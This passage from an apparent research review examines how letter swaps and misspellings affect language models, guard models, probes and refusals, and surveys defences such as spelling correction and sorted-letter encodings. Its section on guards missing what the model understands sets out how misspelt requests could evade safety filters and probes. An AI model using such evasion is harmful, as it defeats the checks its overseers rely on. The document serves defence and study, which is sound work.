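Larger Qwen3 models usually did better than smaller ones, but Llama-3.1-70B did much worse on fully shuffled text than Qwen3-32B, which is less than half its size. Writing out long reasoning before the answer didn't always help. When all the words were shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 58.0% with its reasoning mode on and 71.6% with it off. With the mode on, it scored 88.2% when 70% of the words were shuffled.

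The four edits did far more damage than shuffling because they remove and replace letters, whereas shuffling, like swapping, keeps them all.

Zhuo and colleagues also applied each of the four edits on its own. None lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even at the highest rate. Deletions lowered it the most and insertions the least, with swaps in between. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, in which swaps in only 10% of the words lowered one model's accuracy on maths questions by about a third. The two groups used different models and chose words differently, but neither study explains such a large gap.

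### Silent and written repair

A model could repair a misspelt word by writing out a corrected version of the text and working from that, or by recovering the meaning internally. Zhuo and colleagues call the first mechanism explicit and the second implicit, and they found evidence of both.

When given problems with shuffled words, Qwen3-30B restated almost every one in clean English before solving it. In a test of how much this helped, the model was told either to rewrite the problem first or not to.

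| Words shuffled | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

Telling the model to rewrite the text helped a little when up to 70% of the words were scrambled. But the model kept most of its accuracy even when told not to rewrite. If it obeyed that instruction, it must have recovered most of the words internally. When every word was scrambled, both instructions lowered the score, so a long instruction may be a distraction.

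When the model corrected a damaged "the", it produced the whole word as a single token instead of spelling it out letter by letter. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model had already identified the word before writing it, and that the rewriting mainly helps it piece together the meaning of the whole problem.

Writing out a cleaned-up version of the problem mattered more when the researchers inserted invisible characters between the letters. Qwen3-30B did so for only 67.3% of these problems. It got 49.6% of those right, against 33% of the rest. The difference could arise because the model rewrites easier problems more often, but a further test suggests that rewriting helps. When the researchers showed the model one example of a cleaned-up problem, its overall accuracy rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

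Odd token boundaries seem to cause only a small part of the difficulty. The researchers cut each correctly spelt word at a random point and tokenized the halves separately. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 94.1% to 93.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 93.6% to 93.2%. These models can therefore read a word from unfamiliar pieces when its letters are in order, but scrambling the letters does much more harm.

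Zhuo and colleagues suggest that shuffled words remain readable because of rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding token positions. It represents neighbouring positions similarly, so the model may treat the letters of a word almost as an unordered set. They didn't test this by changing the embedding. Rotary embedding also can't explain the differences in the table, because the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models all use a form of it.

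### Spelling or context?

People who can't make out a word often guess it from the rest of the sentence. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, tested whether language models do the same. They took 7,556 passages and scrambled one long word in each, keeping its first and last letters in place. They varied how many inner letters they scrambled, from none to all, and how many surrounding words they replaced with underscores.

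A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates the vector for every token. At each layer, the researchers compared *x*, the vector for the original word, with *y*, the vector for the last token of the scrambled word. They used cosine similarity, (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In all three Llama models tested, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the two vectors were unrelated at first. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, they became almost identical by the last layer. With all the inner letters scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5. The lightest setting is close to a character swap, since scrambling a quarter of the eight inner letters in a ten-letter word means exchanging two neighbours.

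Removing all the surrounding words reduced the similarity only slightly. When the scrambling was heavier, the models attended more to the pieces of the scrambled word but didn't rely more on context. Attention lets one token draw on information from others, and a model has many separate units, called heads, that do this. A few particular heads made many of the connections between the pieces, with or without context.

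This test probably understates the value of context. Llama models process text from left to right, so a word's vector can't reflect the text after it. In one passage, "relatinioshp" comes before "with the dictator", so those three words can't affect its vector, although the model can still use them when it generates its answer.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. Wei and colleagues think that larger models may treat such words as unrelated to the original. This may be specific to Llama, since Llama-3.1-70B performed poorly on the maths tests with full shuffling, while other large models performed well.

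### Ordinary typing errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on everyday typos in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Their program imitates typos made on each language's usual keyboard by replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping letters, and leaves numbers unchanged.

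The program swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use a different hand for each, because such errors often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. "Furiously" can become "furioulsy", but "stupid" can't become "stuipd", since the right hand types both the "i" and the "p". In the English test, native speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences altered this way natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 altered at random.

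With one error per ten words, larger Gemma models lost less of their original score than smaller ones. The loss was 9.9% for the smallest, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. Qwen models showed no such pattern, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Showing the models more worked examples raised their scores but didn't reduce the damage from errors.

Language mattered at least as much as model size. The Gemma models did slightly better on English with errors than without, but their performance fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Qwen's fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. A filter that handles misspelt English may therefore be much worse at handling misspellings in other languages.

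Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust when they only have to choose a label and fragile when they have to reason. This would suggest that guard models, which choose labels, are fairly robust, but one of the paper's own results casts doubt on the conclusion. On a task with three possible labels, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 55.8% at the lowest error rate and 43.2% at the highest. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On maths problems, where guessing is nearly useless, the same model lost less than a third of its score, falling from 53.8% to 38.8%.

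The source of the errors seems to matter too. On maths problems at the highest error rate, the Gemma model scored 38.8% with the keyboard errors and 12.0% with random ones. The researchers think models have seen many human typing errors in training. However, misspellings taken from Wikipedia's edit history cut the score to 16.4%, close to the score with random errors, although that collection also includes some replaced words. Someone trying to get past a filter can choose swaps that no typist would make.

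None of these figures is for swaps alone, because the study mixes all four kinds of error.

### When the guard misses what the model understands

When a guard model checks the requests, a swap can affect it and the language model differently.

| Guard model | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the request | Understands it | Blocked, as it would have been without the swap |
| Misses it | Understands it | Reaches the model, which may answer or refuse |
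| Recognises it | Doesn't understand it | Blocked |
| Misses it | Doesn't understand it | Gets through, but the answer is useless |

The attacker gains only in the second case, and that requires the language model to read misspelt words better than the guard does.

There is reason to think it often will, because a guard has to check every request without adding much delay, which favours a small model. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model used as a guard typically takes five to ten times as long as a simpler classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten guard models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The models these guards protect can be far larger.

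The maths results give a rough idea of the gap. Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as many guard models, was only 1.2 percentage points behind DeepSeek-Reasoner on unaltered problems. The table shows how far it fell behind on altered ones.

| Share of words altered | Gap with shuffled letters | Gap with four edits per word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 1 point |
| 30% | 25 points | 29 points |
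| 50% | 39 points | 34 points |
| 70% | 54 points | 32 points |
| 100% | 76 points | 14 points |

With four edits per word, the gap is widest when about half the words are altered, because beyond that the larger model can't read the text either. With shuffled letters, the gap keeps growing as more words are shuffled, because DeepSeek-Reasoner can still read the text even when all of them are. No person has to read the text, so it doesn't need to be legible to people.

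These gaps exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because a guard's task is easier than solving a maths problem. The guard may need to recognise only one alarming word, while the language model has to interpret nearly all of the request to answer properly. Suppose a request has four important words, all misspelt, and that recognising either of two of them would be enough for the guard to flag it. The probabilities below are invented.

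| Misspelling | Guard reads each word | Model reads each word | Guard misses both alarming words | Model reads all four words | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 99% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Moderate | 50% | 95% | 25% | 81% | 20% |
| Heavy | 10% | 50% | 81% | 6% | 5% |

Even with moderate misspelling, which gives the model a large advantage on each word, four out of five requests fail. The calculation assumes that the guard and the model make mistakes independently. In practice, a word that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, especially if the same company trained both on similar text, which would reduce the attacker's chances further. But a good model can often understand a request without one of the four words, which would increase them.

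A guard can also check the answer instead of the request. Kuamr and colleagues define a guardrail as a filter between the language model's output and the user. Language models normally answer a misspelt question in correct spelling, so a swap in the request does not hide the answer from the guard. Some guard models give a different verdict when the same answer is phrased differently, which is the subject of *Guarding the Meaning* (2025). But an attacker who alters only the request has no direct control over how the answer is phrased.

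### What the guard-model tests cover

None of this shows how often swaps get past real guard models, and the large comparisons of guards don't measure it. Young's comparison used 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, including requests presented as academic research, requests presented as business tasks, and attempts to override the model's instructions. None of the categories he describes is for misspelt text.

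Kumar and colleagues tested several guardrails, including one sold by their employer, Enkrypt AI. They used requests for harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and what they call obfuscation attacks, which are paraphrases, hypothetical questions and encoded text. A guard's obfuscation score in that study therefore does not show how it would handle a character swap.

Young's results show that a guard can do well on familiar prompts and badly on new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard overall, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of the 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the guards had seen many of the public prompts in training. The new prompts were also subtler, and nearly all were harmful, whereas the public collections contained many harmless ones. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the whole drop. In a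 misspelt request, by contrast, the subject may be ordinary and only the spelling unfamiliar.

Some guard models miss so many harmful prompts that character swaps could hardly make them worse. The LlamaGuard models in Young's comparison caught 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful prompts and let through 97% to 99% of the harmless ones.

*PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish-language test of guard models, is better suited to this. It has 900 examples: 200 safe ones and 50 for each of 14 kinds of hazard. It also includes an altered copy of the whole set, so anyone can compare a guard's verdicts on the same example with and without damage. But the alterations include changed accents, keyboard slips and scanning errors as well as swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, so the overall score on the altered copy can't show how much harm the swaps did.

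The closest result to a swap-only test is the drop in accuracy that Kang and colleagues found for OpenAI's Moderation service. *Guarding the Meaning* counts that service and Perspective as guard models, so in a broad sense Kang and colleagues measured how swaps affect a guard. But they tested abusive comments, whereas a request for dangerous information may contain no abusive words, and a guard may have to judge it by its overall meaning.

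A company can also monitor a language model with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input and judges, for instance, whether a request is malicious. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors break probes even though the model mostly responds as before. The mismatch can therefore occur even when the classifier uses the same vectors that the model uses to understand the request.

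The experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest a possible reason. The vector for a scrambled word starts out unrelated to the original word's vector and comes to resemble it only gradually over successive layers. A probe attached to an early layer would read the vector before the two were similar enough. If that is the cause, attaching the probe to a later layer should help, at least with light misspelling.

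### Do refusals survive misspelling?

The language model may still refuse a request that gets past the guard. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests it should turn down. If nearly all of those examples are spelt correctly, the model might learn to refuse particular wordings and miss the same request when it is misspelt, even though it understands the words well enough to answer. The studies described here don't demonstrate this, though people who worry about misspelt requests often assume it.

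Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect support. They compared each model before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more resistant to typing errors, and in many cases the tuned model lost at least as many points as the untuned one. On maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% when the error rate was 40%. So the benefits of training on requests don't automatically carry over to misspelt ones.

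Still, a wrong answer to a maths problem usually means that the model misread something, whereas a swap defeats a refusal only if the model reads the request correctly and then fails to react to it as it normally would.

The order in which a model processes text could make that possible. Young cites research suggesting that safety behaviour may depend on particular layers. If those layers come before the model has finished repairing a misspelt word, it might understand the word too late to trigger a refusal. Layers that come afterwards should process a lightly misspelt request almost as they would a correctly spelt one. Neither Young nor Wei and colleagues tested this.

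Writing out a scrambled request in correct spelling should make a model more likely to refuse it when it ought to, because the model can then use the corrected text when deciding how to respond. Qwen3-30B wrote out such corrections for nearly every shuffled maths problem, but that result does not show whether models do the same with requests they ought to refuse.

The most direct evidence comes from *Latent Undertow*, which compared three models' responses to 50 harmless and 50 malicious prompts with their responses to misspelt versions of the same prompts. One misspelt set had three or four altered characters per prompt, and the other had an alteration in every second word. Another language model judged whether each pair of responses had the same intent and whether they were equivalent. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are as follows.

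| Prompts | Misspelling | Same intent | Equivalent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3 or 4 characters | 100% | 82% |
| Malicious | 3 or 4 characters | 98% | 82% |
| Harmless | Every second word | 84% | 50% |
| Malicious | Every second word | 98% | 63% |

The judge refused to assess one of the malicious prompts, which left 49, so a rate of 98% means that the intent changed for only one prompt. A switch from refusing to complying presumably counts as a change of intent. If so, misspelling changed this model's decision on at most one of the 49 prompts, even when it affected every second word.

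Heavier misspelling affected the harmless prompts more than the malicious ones, changing the intent for eight out of 50. This would be expected if the model refused most of the malicious prompts in both versions, since refusals resemble each other while a helpful answer can go wrong in many ways.

These results count against the idea that misspelling easily defeats refusals, but the test is small. With one change in 49 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in ten. The percentages also don't show how many of the malicious prompts the model refused in their original spelling. If it complied with some of them, an unchanged intent for those prompts wouldn't show whether refusals survive misspelling. The researchers also wanted misspellings that didn't change the model's behaviour, because they were studying the probe, so they weren't looking for the ones most likely to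 get an answer.

An 8-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to how the largest models behave. It may fail to interpret some of the misspelt requests, so it can't answer them usefully even if it doesn't refuse. A larger model can interpret more of them, which gives it more opportunities both to refuse correctly and to answer when it shouldn't.

None of these studies gives the share of requests that a model released in 2026 refuses in their normal spelling but answers usefully after a swap. A figure based on single attempts would understate the risk, because submitting many randomly altered copies of a request raises the chance that one will succeed.

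## Repairing or ignoring letter order before classification

A site can clean up each text before classifying it, without changing the classifier. It can guess which word the writer meant and restore it, or discard the order of the letters so that "stupid" and "stuipd" become the same input.

### Guessing the intended word

Many spelling correctors use the noisy channel model, which treats a misspelling as a correct word that was garbled on its way to the reader. Given a typed string *x*, the program chooses the word *w* that maximizes P(*x*|*w*) × P(*w*). P(*w*) is the probability that a writer would use *w*, and P(*x*|*w*) is the probability that someone who meant *w* would type *x*. By Bayes' rule, the chosen word is the most probable one given *x*.

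The program estimates P(*x*|*w*) from a collection of real errors. For a swap of "ca", it counts how often people typed "ac" instead and divides by the number of times "ca" should have appeared. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through the misspelling "acress" in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*. Four of the candidate corrections follow.

| Intended word | Error | P(*x*\|*w*) | P(*w*) | Product × 10⁹ |
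|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | "e" for "o" | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | missing "t" | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| access | "r" for "c" | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |
| caress | "ca" swapped | 0.00000164 | 0.00000170 | 0.0028 |

The program changes "acress" to "across", but the writer meant "actress" in the phrase "versatile acress whose". In a large collection of American English, "actress" is about 170 times as likely as "across" to be followed by "whose". When the program uses the neighbouring words to estimate P(*w*), "actress" becomes about 2,000 times as probable as "across", which corrects the mistake.

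Deliberate letter swaps differ from typical typing errors, so the estimates of P(*x*|*w*) are wrong for them. This often does no harm, because the program only compares candidates, and "stupid" is the only ordinary word within one edit of "stuipd". Short words are harder to correct. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019), which repairs deliberate misspellings before the text reaches a profanity or spam filter, gives the example "Please pya any fees". "Pya" is one edit from "pay", "pea", "pa" and "ya", and only the word "fees" makes it clear that "pay" was meant.

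A swap that produces a real word, such as "trail" for "trial", is harder still to correct because a dictionary lookup won't flag it. The corrector has to treat every word as a possible error. In one model that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a typed word is correct with a probability of, say, 0.95, and the program divides the other 0.05 equally among similar words. If there are five similar words, each gets 0.01, so the context has to favour one of them by more than 95 to 1 before the program changes anything. The swap will usually survive if the attacker writes a sentence in which both words make sense.

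### Discarding the order of the inner letters

An order-insensitive encoding doesn't need to guess. It keeps a word's first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between.

| Typed | First | Inner letters, sorted | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | s | i, p, t, u | d |
| stuipd (internal swap) | s | i, p, t, u | d |
| sutpid (internal swap) | s | i, p, t, u | d |
| stupdi (swap at the end) | s | d, p, t, u | i |
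| stupd (deletion) | s | p, t, u | d |
| stuppid (insertion) | s | i, p, p, t, u | d |
| stupod (substitution) | s | o, p, t, u | d |

Internal swaps leave the encoding unchanged, however many there are. A classifier that receives only the encoding must therefore give "stuipd" the same score as "stupid", and an attacker can't find an exception by sending more queries. The other edits do change the encoding.

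A defence that ignores the order of only the inner letters misses swaps that involve a word's first or last letter. It would miss both examples printed in the two swap-only tests of toxicity classifiers, "haet" for "hate" and "idito" for "idiot". Sorting all the letters would catch them, but it would also make "hate" identical to "heat".

Keyword filters can use the same trick by sorting the inner letters of every listed word and every incoming word. "Cheat" and "chaet" both become "caeht". OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a guide from a software-security organisation, recommends an equivalent check for text sent to language models. A word matches a listed word if it has the same first and last letters and the same inner letters in any order. Open Identity Platform (2026) describes a similar filter for a gateway that screens requests to a language model. Its list includes "system"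 and "bypass", and it skips words of fewer than four letters, which have too few inner letters to swap.

A ready-made classifier such as BERT can't make good use of "caeht", since its tokenizer would break the string into unhelpful pieces. Developers therefore have to train a model on encoded text or turn the encoding back into a real word.

*Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that recognizes words while ignoring the order of their inner letters. The network receives each word as three lists of 76 numbers, one for each possible character. One list marks the first letter, another marks the last, and the third counts the letters between them. For "University", the third list has a 2 for "i" and a 1 for each of the other inner letters. The network processes the sentence word by word, carrying information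 forward from earlier words, and for each one picks the most probable of 10,000 words.

| Program | Inner letters jumbled | One inner letter deleted | One inner letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-character network | 98.96% | 85.74% | 96.70% |
| Enchant, a common spelling checker | 57.15% | 37.01% | 88.54% |
| Character-level network | 17.17% | 21.30% | 35.00% |

The figures are the share of misspelt words that each program restored. Enchant probably did badly on jumbled words because spelling checkers look for words only a few edits away, and a heavily jumbled word is many edits from the original. It would presumably do better on single swaps. Deletions are the hardest for the semi-character network because they destroy information, so "mss" might be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

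When the network failed on a jumbled word, it usually confused a pair such as "form" and "from" or "trail" and "trial", or got a capital letter wrong. A version that treated all the letters, including the first and last, as an unordered collection still restored 96.79% of words. That version would cover "haet", but would need context to distinguish it from "heat".

### How many words become indistinguishable

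Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, sorted the inner letters of all 1,094,782 word forms in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. Only 1,372, or about one in 800, ended up with the same encoding as another word.

That understates how often the problem would affect a filter, because many of the colliding words are common. They occur 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in total. The corpus has roughly 100 million words, so about one word in forty of ordinary text collides with another. The count of word forms is also inflated, because Sperduti and Moreo split the text only at spaces, which probably left punctuation attached to many forms.

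When every letter was sorted, including the first and last, 13,904 forms collided. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues report far more collisions, 312,790 among 466,551 dictionary words, when a program treats each word as a bag of characters. They use this to argue against such encodings. But they also say that the bag catches "pleease" for "please", so they seem to have ignored how many times each letter occurs, as well as its position. The semi-character encoding keeps the letter counts and the outer letters, so their criticism mostly doesn't apply to it.

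When two words share an encoding, as "form" and "from" do, context usually shows which one the writer meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word in 2,551,690 sentences and had BERT choose between the real words with that encoding. BERT chose correctly 96.58% of the time. The rest of each sentence was correctly spelt, which makes the task easier than it would be in a text full of swaps. Always choosing the more common word would probably also score well, because "from" is much more common than "form".

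Accuracy on some words was also much lower than the average. BERT was right 99.7% of the time when the word was "form" but only 39.1% of the time when it was "spectre" rather than "sceptre", which is worse than chance. An attacker can look for words like "spectre". Few insults can be turned into another real word by reordering their letters, though, and a moderator can check a list of banned words for such pairs in advance.

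Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, one on normal text and one on text with the inner letters of each word sorted. On a standard set of language tasks, the normal model averaged 0.712 and the sorted-text model 0.675. The sorted-text model reached 0.709 after four times as much training, so sorting preserves most of the information. This comparison favours the sorted text, because they didn't give the normal model the extra training. The sorted-text model was still weaker at judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

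### A word recogniser against a thorough attacker

Sakaguchi and colleagues tested random misspellings. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton put a similar network in front of several classifiers and attacked the whole system with the most damaging misspellings they could find.

The main test used film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attacker could swap, delete, insert or replace inner letters, but couldn't change very common words or words of fewer than four letters. For attacks with one edit, the program tried every permitted edit until the classifier gave the wrong label. For two edits, it kept the single edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most, then tried every edit to the remaining words. This avoids testing every pair but can miss a pair that works, so the true accuracy against two edits may be lower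 than reported.

Pruthi and colleagues define robustness as

R = E*ₛ* [ min over *s′* in A(*s*) of 1[C(*s′*) = *y*] ]

A(*s*) is the set of permitted altered versions of the text *s*, C is the classifier and *y* is the correct label. The bracketed term is 1 if the classifier's label is correct and 0 otherwise. Taking the minimum means a review counts as correct only if the classifier labels every altered version correctly, and E*ₛ* averages the result over all reviews.

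The recogniser had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so the researchers tried three ways of handling a word it didn't recognise: passing the word on unchanged, using a background recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing the word with "a", which gives the classifier almost no information about the review.

| System | Unaltered | One swap | Two swaps | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
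|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3% | 64.1% | 47.4% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 89.6% | 69.2% | 52.9% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker, then BERT | 89.0% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 89.8% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background model for unknown words | 89.3% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

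A single well-chosen swap lowered BERT's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and adversarial training recovered only five of them. Swaps had no effect when the recogniser processed the text first and replaced unknown words with the neutral word "a". The recogniser's encoding ignores the order of inner letters, so swapping them doesn't change its output. This guarantee fails if the recogniser passes unknown words on, because the swapped letters then reach BERT.

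Two of the other classifiers lost 0.1 to 0.2 points of accuracy after a second swap, even with the neutral word. That shouldn't happen in theory, and the paper doesn't explain it.

With the same defence, accuracy fell to 75.0% when the attack could use every kind of edit. Insertions were the most damaging single type, reducing accuracy to 78.0%. The recogniser gives complete protection only against swaps, which were also the weakest attack on BERT without any defence.

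People could still understand the altered reviews. In a check, 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, as did 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

### Why the most accurate recogniser protected less

The recogniser with the lowest word error, the share of words it gets wrong, does not always give the best protection. Of the three compared, the background model had the lowest word error, but the neutral word protected better against mixed edits.

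The explanation lies in sensitivity, the quantity introduced earlier to compare word-list and character models. Suppose there are *n* altered versions of a text, *s′*₁ to *s′ₙ*. The recogniser W corrects each one, and V converts the result into the tokens that the classifier receives. Then

S = E*ₛ* [ (number of different results among V(W(*s′*₁)), …, V(W(*s′ₙ*))) / *n* ]

Word error describes how a recogniser handles the average misspelling, but an attacker needs only one misspelling that works. Suppose one recogniser restores 195 of the 201 possible insertions in "beautiful" and turns the other six into six different wrong words. The attacker then has seven different inputs to try on the classifier, a sensitivity of 7/201. A second recogniser that always produces "a" has a far higher word error, but it gives the attacker only one input to try, a sensitivity of 1/201.

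| Treatment of unknown words | Word error | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy after one edit of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The classifier with a fixed word list turns any unknown word into the same token, so passing the word on makes the system no more sensitive than replacing it with "a". Both methods had a sensitivity of 11.3% and left the classifier with 63.2% accuracy. The background model had a higher sensitivity, 13.1%, and left the classifier with only 59.6% accuracy, despite its lower word error. This pattern fits the explanation, but three recognisers are too few to establish a general rule.

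For swaps alone, the background model did slightly better than the other recogniser with BERT, at 89.1% compared with 88.3%. Neither recogniser left the attacker much to exploit, so the background model did better by damaging ordinary text less.

Film reviews also make replacing unrecognised words with a neutral word, such as "a", look more effective than it may be for filtering abuse. A review usually has several words that show whether the writer liked the film, so losing one often doesn't matter. An abusive comment may have only one insult. If an attacker inserts a letter that stops the recogniser from identifying the insult, replacing it with "a" removes the evidence the filter needs. A moderator might do better to inspect comments with unrecognisable words more closely.

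### Giving similar words the same code

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, tried to guarantee robustness to all four kinds of edit. They allowed one edit per word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Under this rule, even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions.

One method sorts 100,000 common words into groups and replaces each word with the most common member of its group. It is safest to group two words together if they can produce the same misspelling. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing, so it is harmless only if "at" and "aunt" are in the same group. Following this rule strictly links words in long chains, which puts many words that have little in common in the same group.

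Jones and colleagues call the two competing aims stability, meaning misspellings don't change a word's code, and fidelity, meaning different words keep different codes. Giving every word the same code would be perfectly stable but useless. Their better version merges two groups only when doing so improves a weighted total of the two aims. It assigns each misspelling to the most common word that could have produced it.

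They tested the method with BERT on six language tasks, including film reviews.

| System | Misspellings allowed | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | One edit in every word | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| Pruthi's recogniser and BERT | One edit in every word | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| Grouped words and BERT | One edit in every word | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| BERT alone | Any scramble of inner letters | 86.2% | 15.7% |
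| Sorted inner letters and BERT | Any scramble of inner letters | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The 71.3% is a worst case because each text has so few possible codes that the researchers could test essentially all of them. Two thirds of the film reviews had only one possible code, whatever the attacker did. For the systems without codes, the researchers had to use a limited search, so a better attack could lower the figures of 6.6%, 35.3% and 15.7%.

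The recogniser's score of 35.3% is much lower than the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reported, but their tests used only film reviews and let the attacker edit only one word. When the attacker could edit every word, the recogniser scored 53.2% on film reviews.

As the last row of the table shows, protecting only against rearranged inner letters lowered scores on unaltered text by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 10.1 for protection against all four edits. On film reviews alone, the drops were 0.6 and 10.7 points. Scores fell more on tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that sorting would do less harm to a classifier that looks for insults than to a guard model that has to interpret a whole request, though these studies tested neither kind of system.

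### Facebook's pipeline

Bhalerao and colleagues developed their defence against posts that beg for likes and shares. They list ten ways people disguise such posts, including swaps, as in "Plaese like adn sahre". Two fixed rules undo several of the other disguises by removing characters inserted between letters and converting look-alikes to ordinary letters. Neither rule changes letter order, so swaps remain in the text at the next step.

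That step gives similar vectors to words with similar spellings. The program scores each word against about 385 reference words by dividing the length of the shorter word by the Levenshtein distance between the two. If "stupid" were a reference word, "stupd" would score 5/1 = 5, but "stuipd" would score only 6/2 = 3, because Levenshtein distance counts a swap as two edits. Counting a swap as one edit would be an easy improvement. A small neural network then combines these scores with information about nearby words.

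The vectors still handled swaps better than fastText's, which are built from groups of letters. In tests on words from Facebook posts, a swap moved a word's vector by 17.5% of the average distance between two random words, compared with 35.1% for fastText.

The results for the full classifier are less favourable. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random begging post above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

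| System | Original posts | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules and the new vectors | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT alone | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| fastText alone (10,000 training posts) | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| Two rules and fastText (10,000 training posts) | 0.792 | 0.751 |

The new vectors' performance dropped the least, but fastText with the same two rules did better on disguised posts than the new vectors did on the originals. Most of the benefit seems to come from the rules, which do nothing about swaps. The test applied one of the ten disguises at random to each word, so only about a tenth of the alterations were swaps, and nobody chose them to fool the classifier.

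### Names, slang, code and other languages

Correctors damage rare, correctly spelt words. Pruthi and colleagues saw this when they tested whether BERT could tell if two sentences meant the same thing. When the corrector replaced words it didn't recognise with "a", accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 84%, because it wrongly changed the names of people and organisations. Leaving unrecognised words unchanged caused no loss, and accuracy was still 84.5% after one edit. The test had only 200 examples.

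Slang and brand names cause the same trouble. Jurafsky and Martin cite a study in which a 100,000-word dictionary contained only 73% of the different words in a set of web searches, missing words such as "pics", "multiplayer" and "xbox". A larger dictionary taken from the web covers more slang but also includes common misspellings, which the corrector may accept as words. In moderation, the most important words are often new insults, and a corrector that doesn't know one may change it into something harmless.

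More cautious systems change a word only if the alternative is much more probable, and they never change numbers or single letters. This protects names, but it also leaves more of an attacker's swaps uncorrected.

Program code is full of abbreviations and invented names that look like misspellings, such as "usr" for "user". Correcting them in a request to a language model could break the code. It is safer to correct a copy for the filter and give the model the original text. The filter can also score both versions and keep the higher score, so that a mistaken correction can't hide an insult. This requires running the classifier twice and will flag more harmless text.

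Most of this evidence is about English. Sperduti and Moreo counted collisions only in English, though they mention an earlier system that encodes the beginning, middle and end of each word separately and also worked well in Russian and Turkish. Sorting also requires finding where words begin and end, which is harder in languages written without spaces. In Korean, a developer would have to decide whether to sort whole syllable blocks or the letters inside them.

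Sorting a few letters per word adds almost no delay. A semi-character recogniser has to run a neural network, but the network can be very small. Sakaguchi and colleagues got 98.48% accuracy on jumbled words with a version of about 2 megabytes, though they didn't report how long it took to process a message. Asking a large language model to rewrite each message would probably repair more kinds of damage, but the filter couldn't start until the model had finished.

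## Noisy training, character-level models and random smoothing

A site can also leave misspellings uncorrected and use a classifier that works despite them. Developers can train the classifier on misspelt text, give it single characters or bytes instead of word pieces, or run it on many randomly altered copies of a message and take the most common answer.

### Training on misspelt text

The simplest method, random augmentation, adds random spelling errors to the training texts and keeps their labels. Training on "you are stuipd" with the label "insult" adjusts the model's vectors for the pieces of "stuipd". A word has so few internal swaps that a large training set can include every swap of a common insult many times, but it can't include those of an insult that people invent after training ends.

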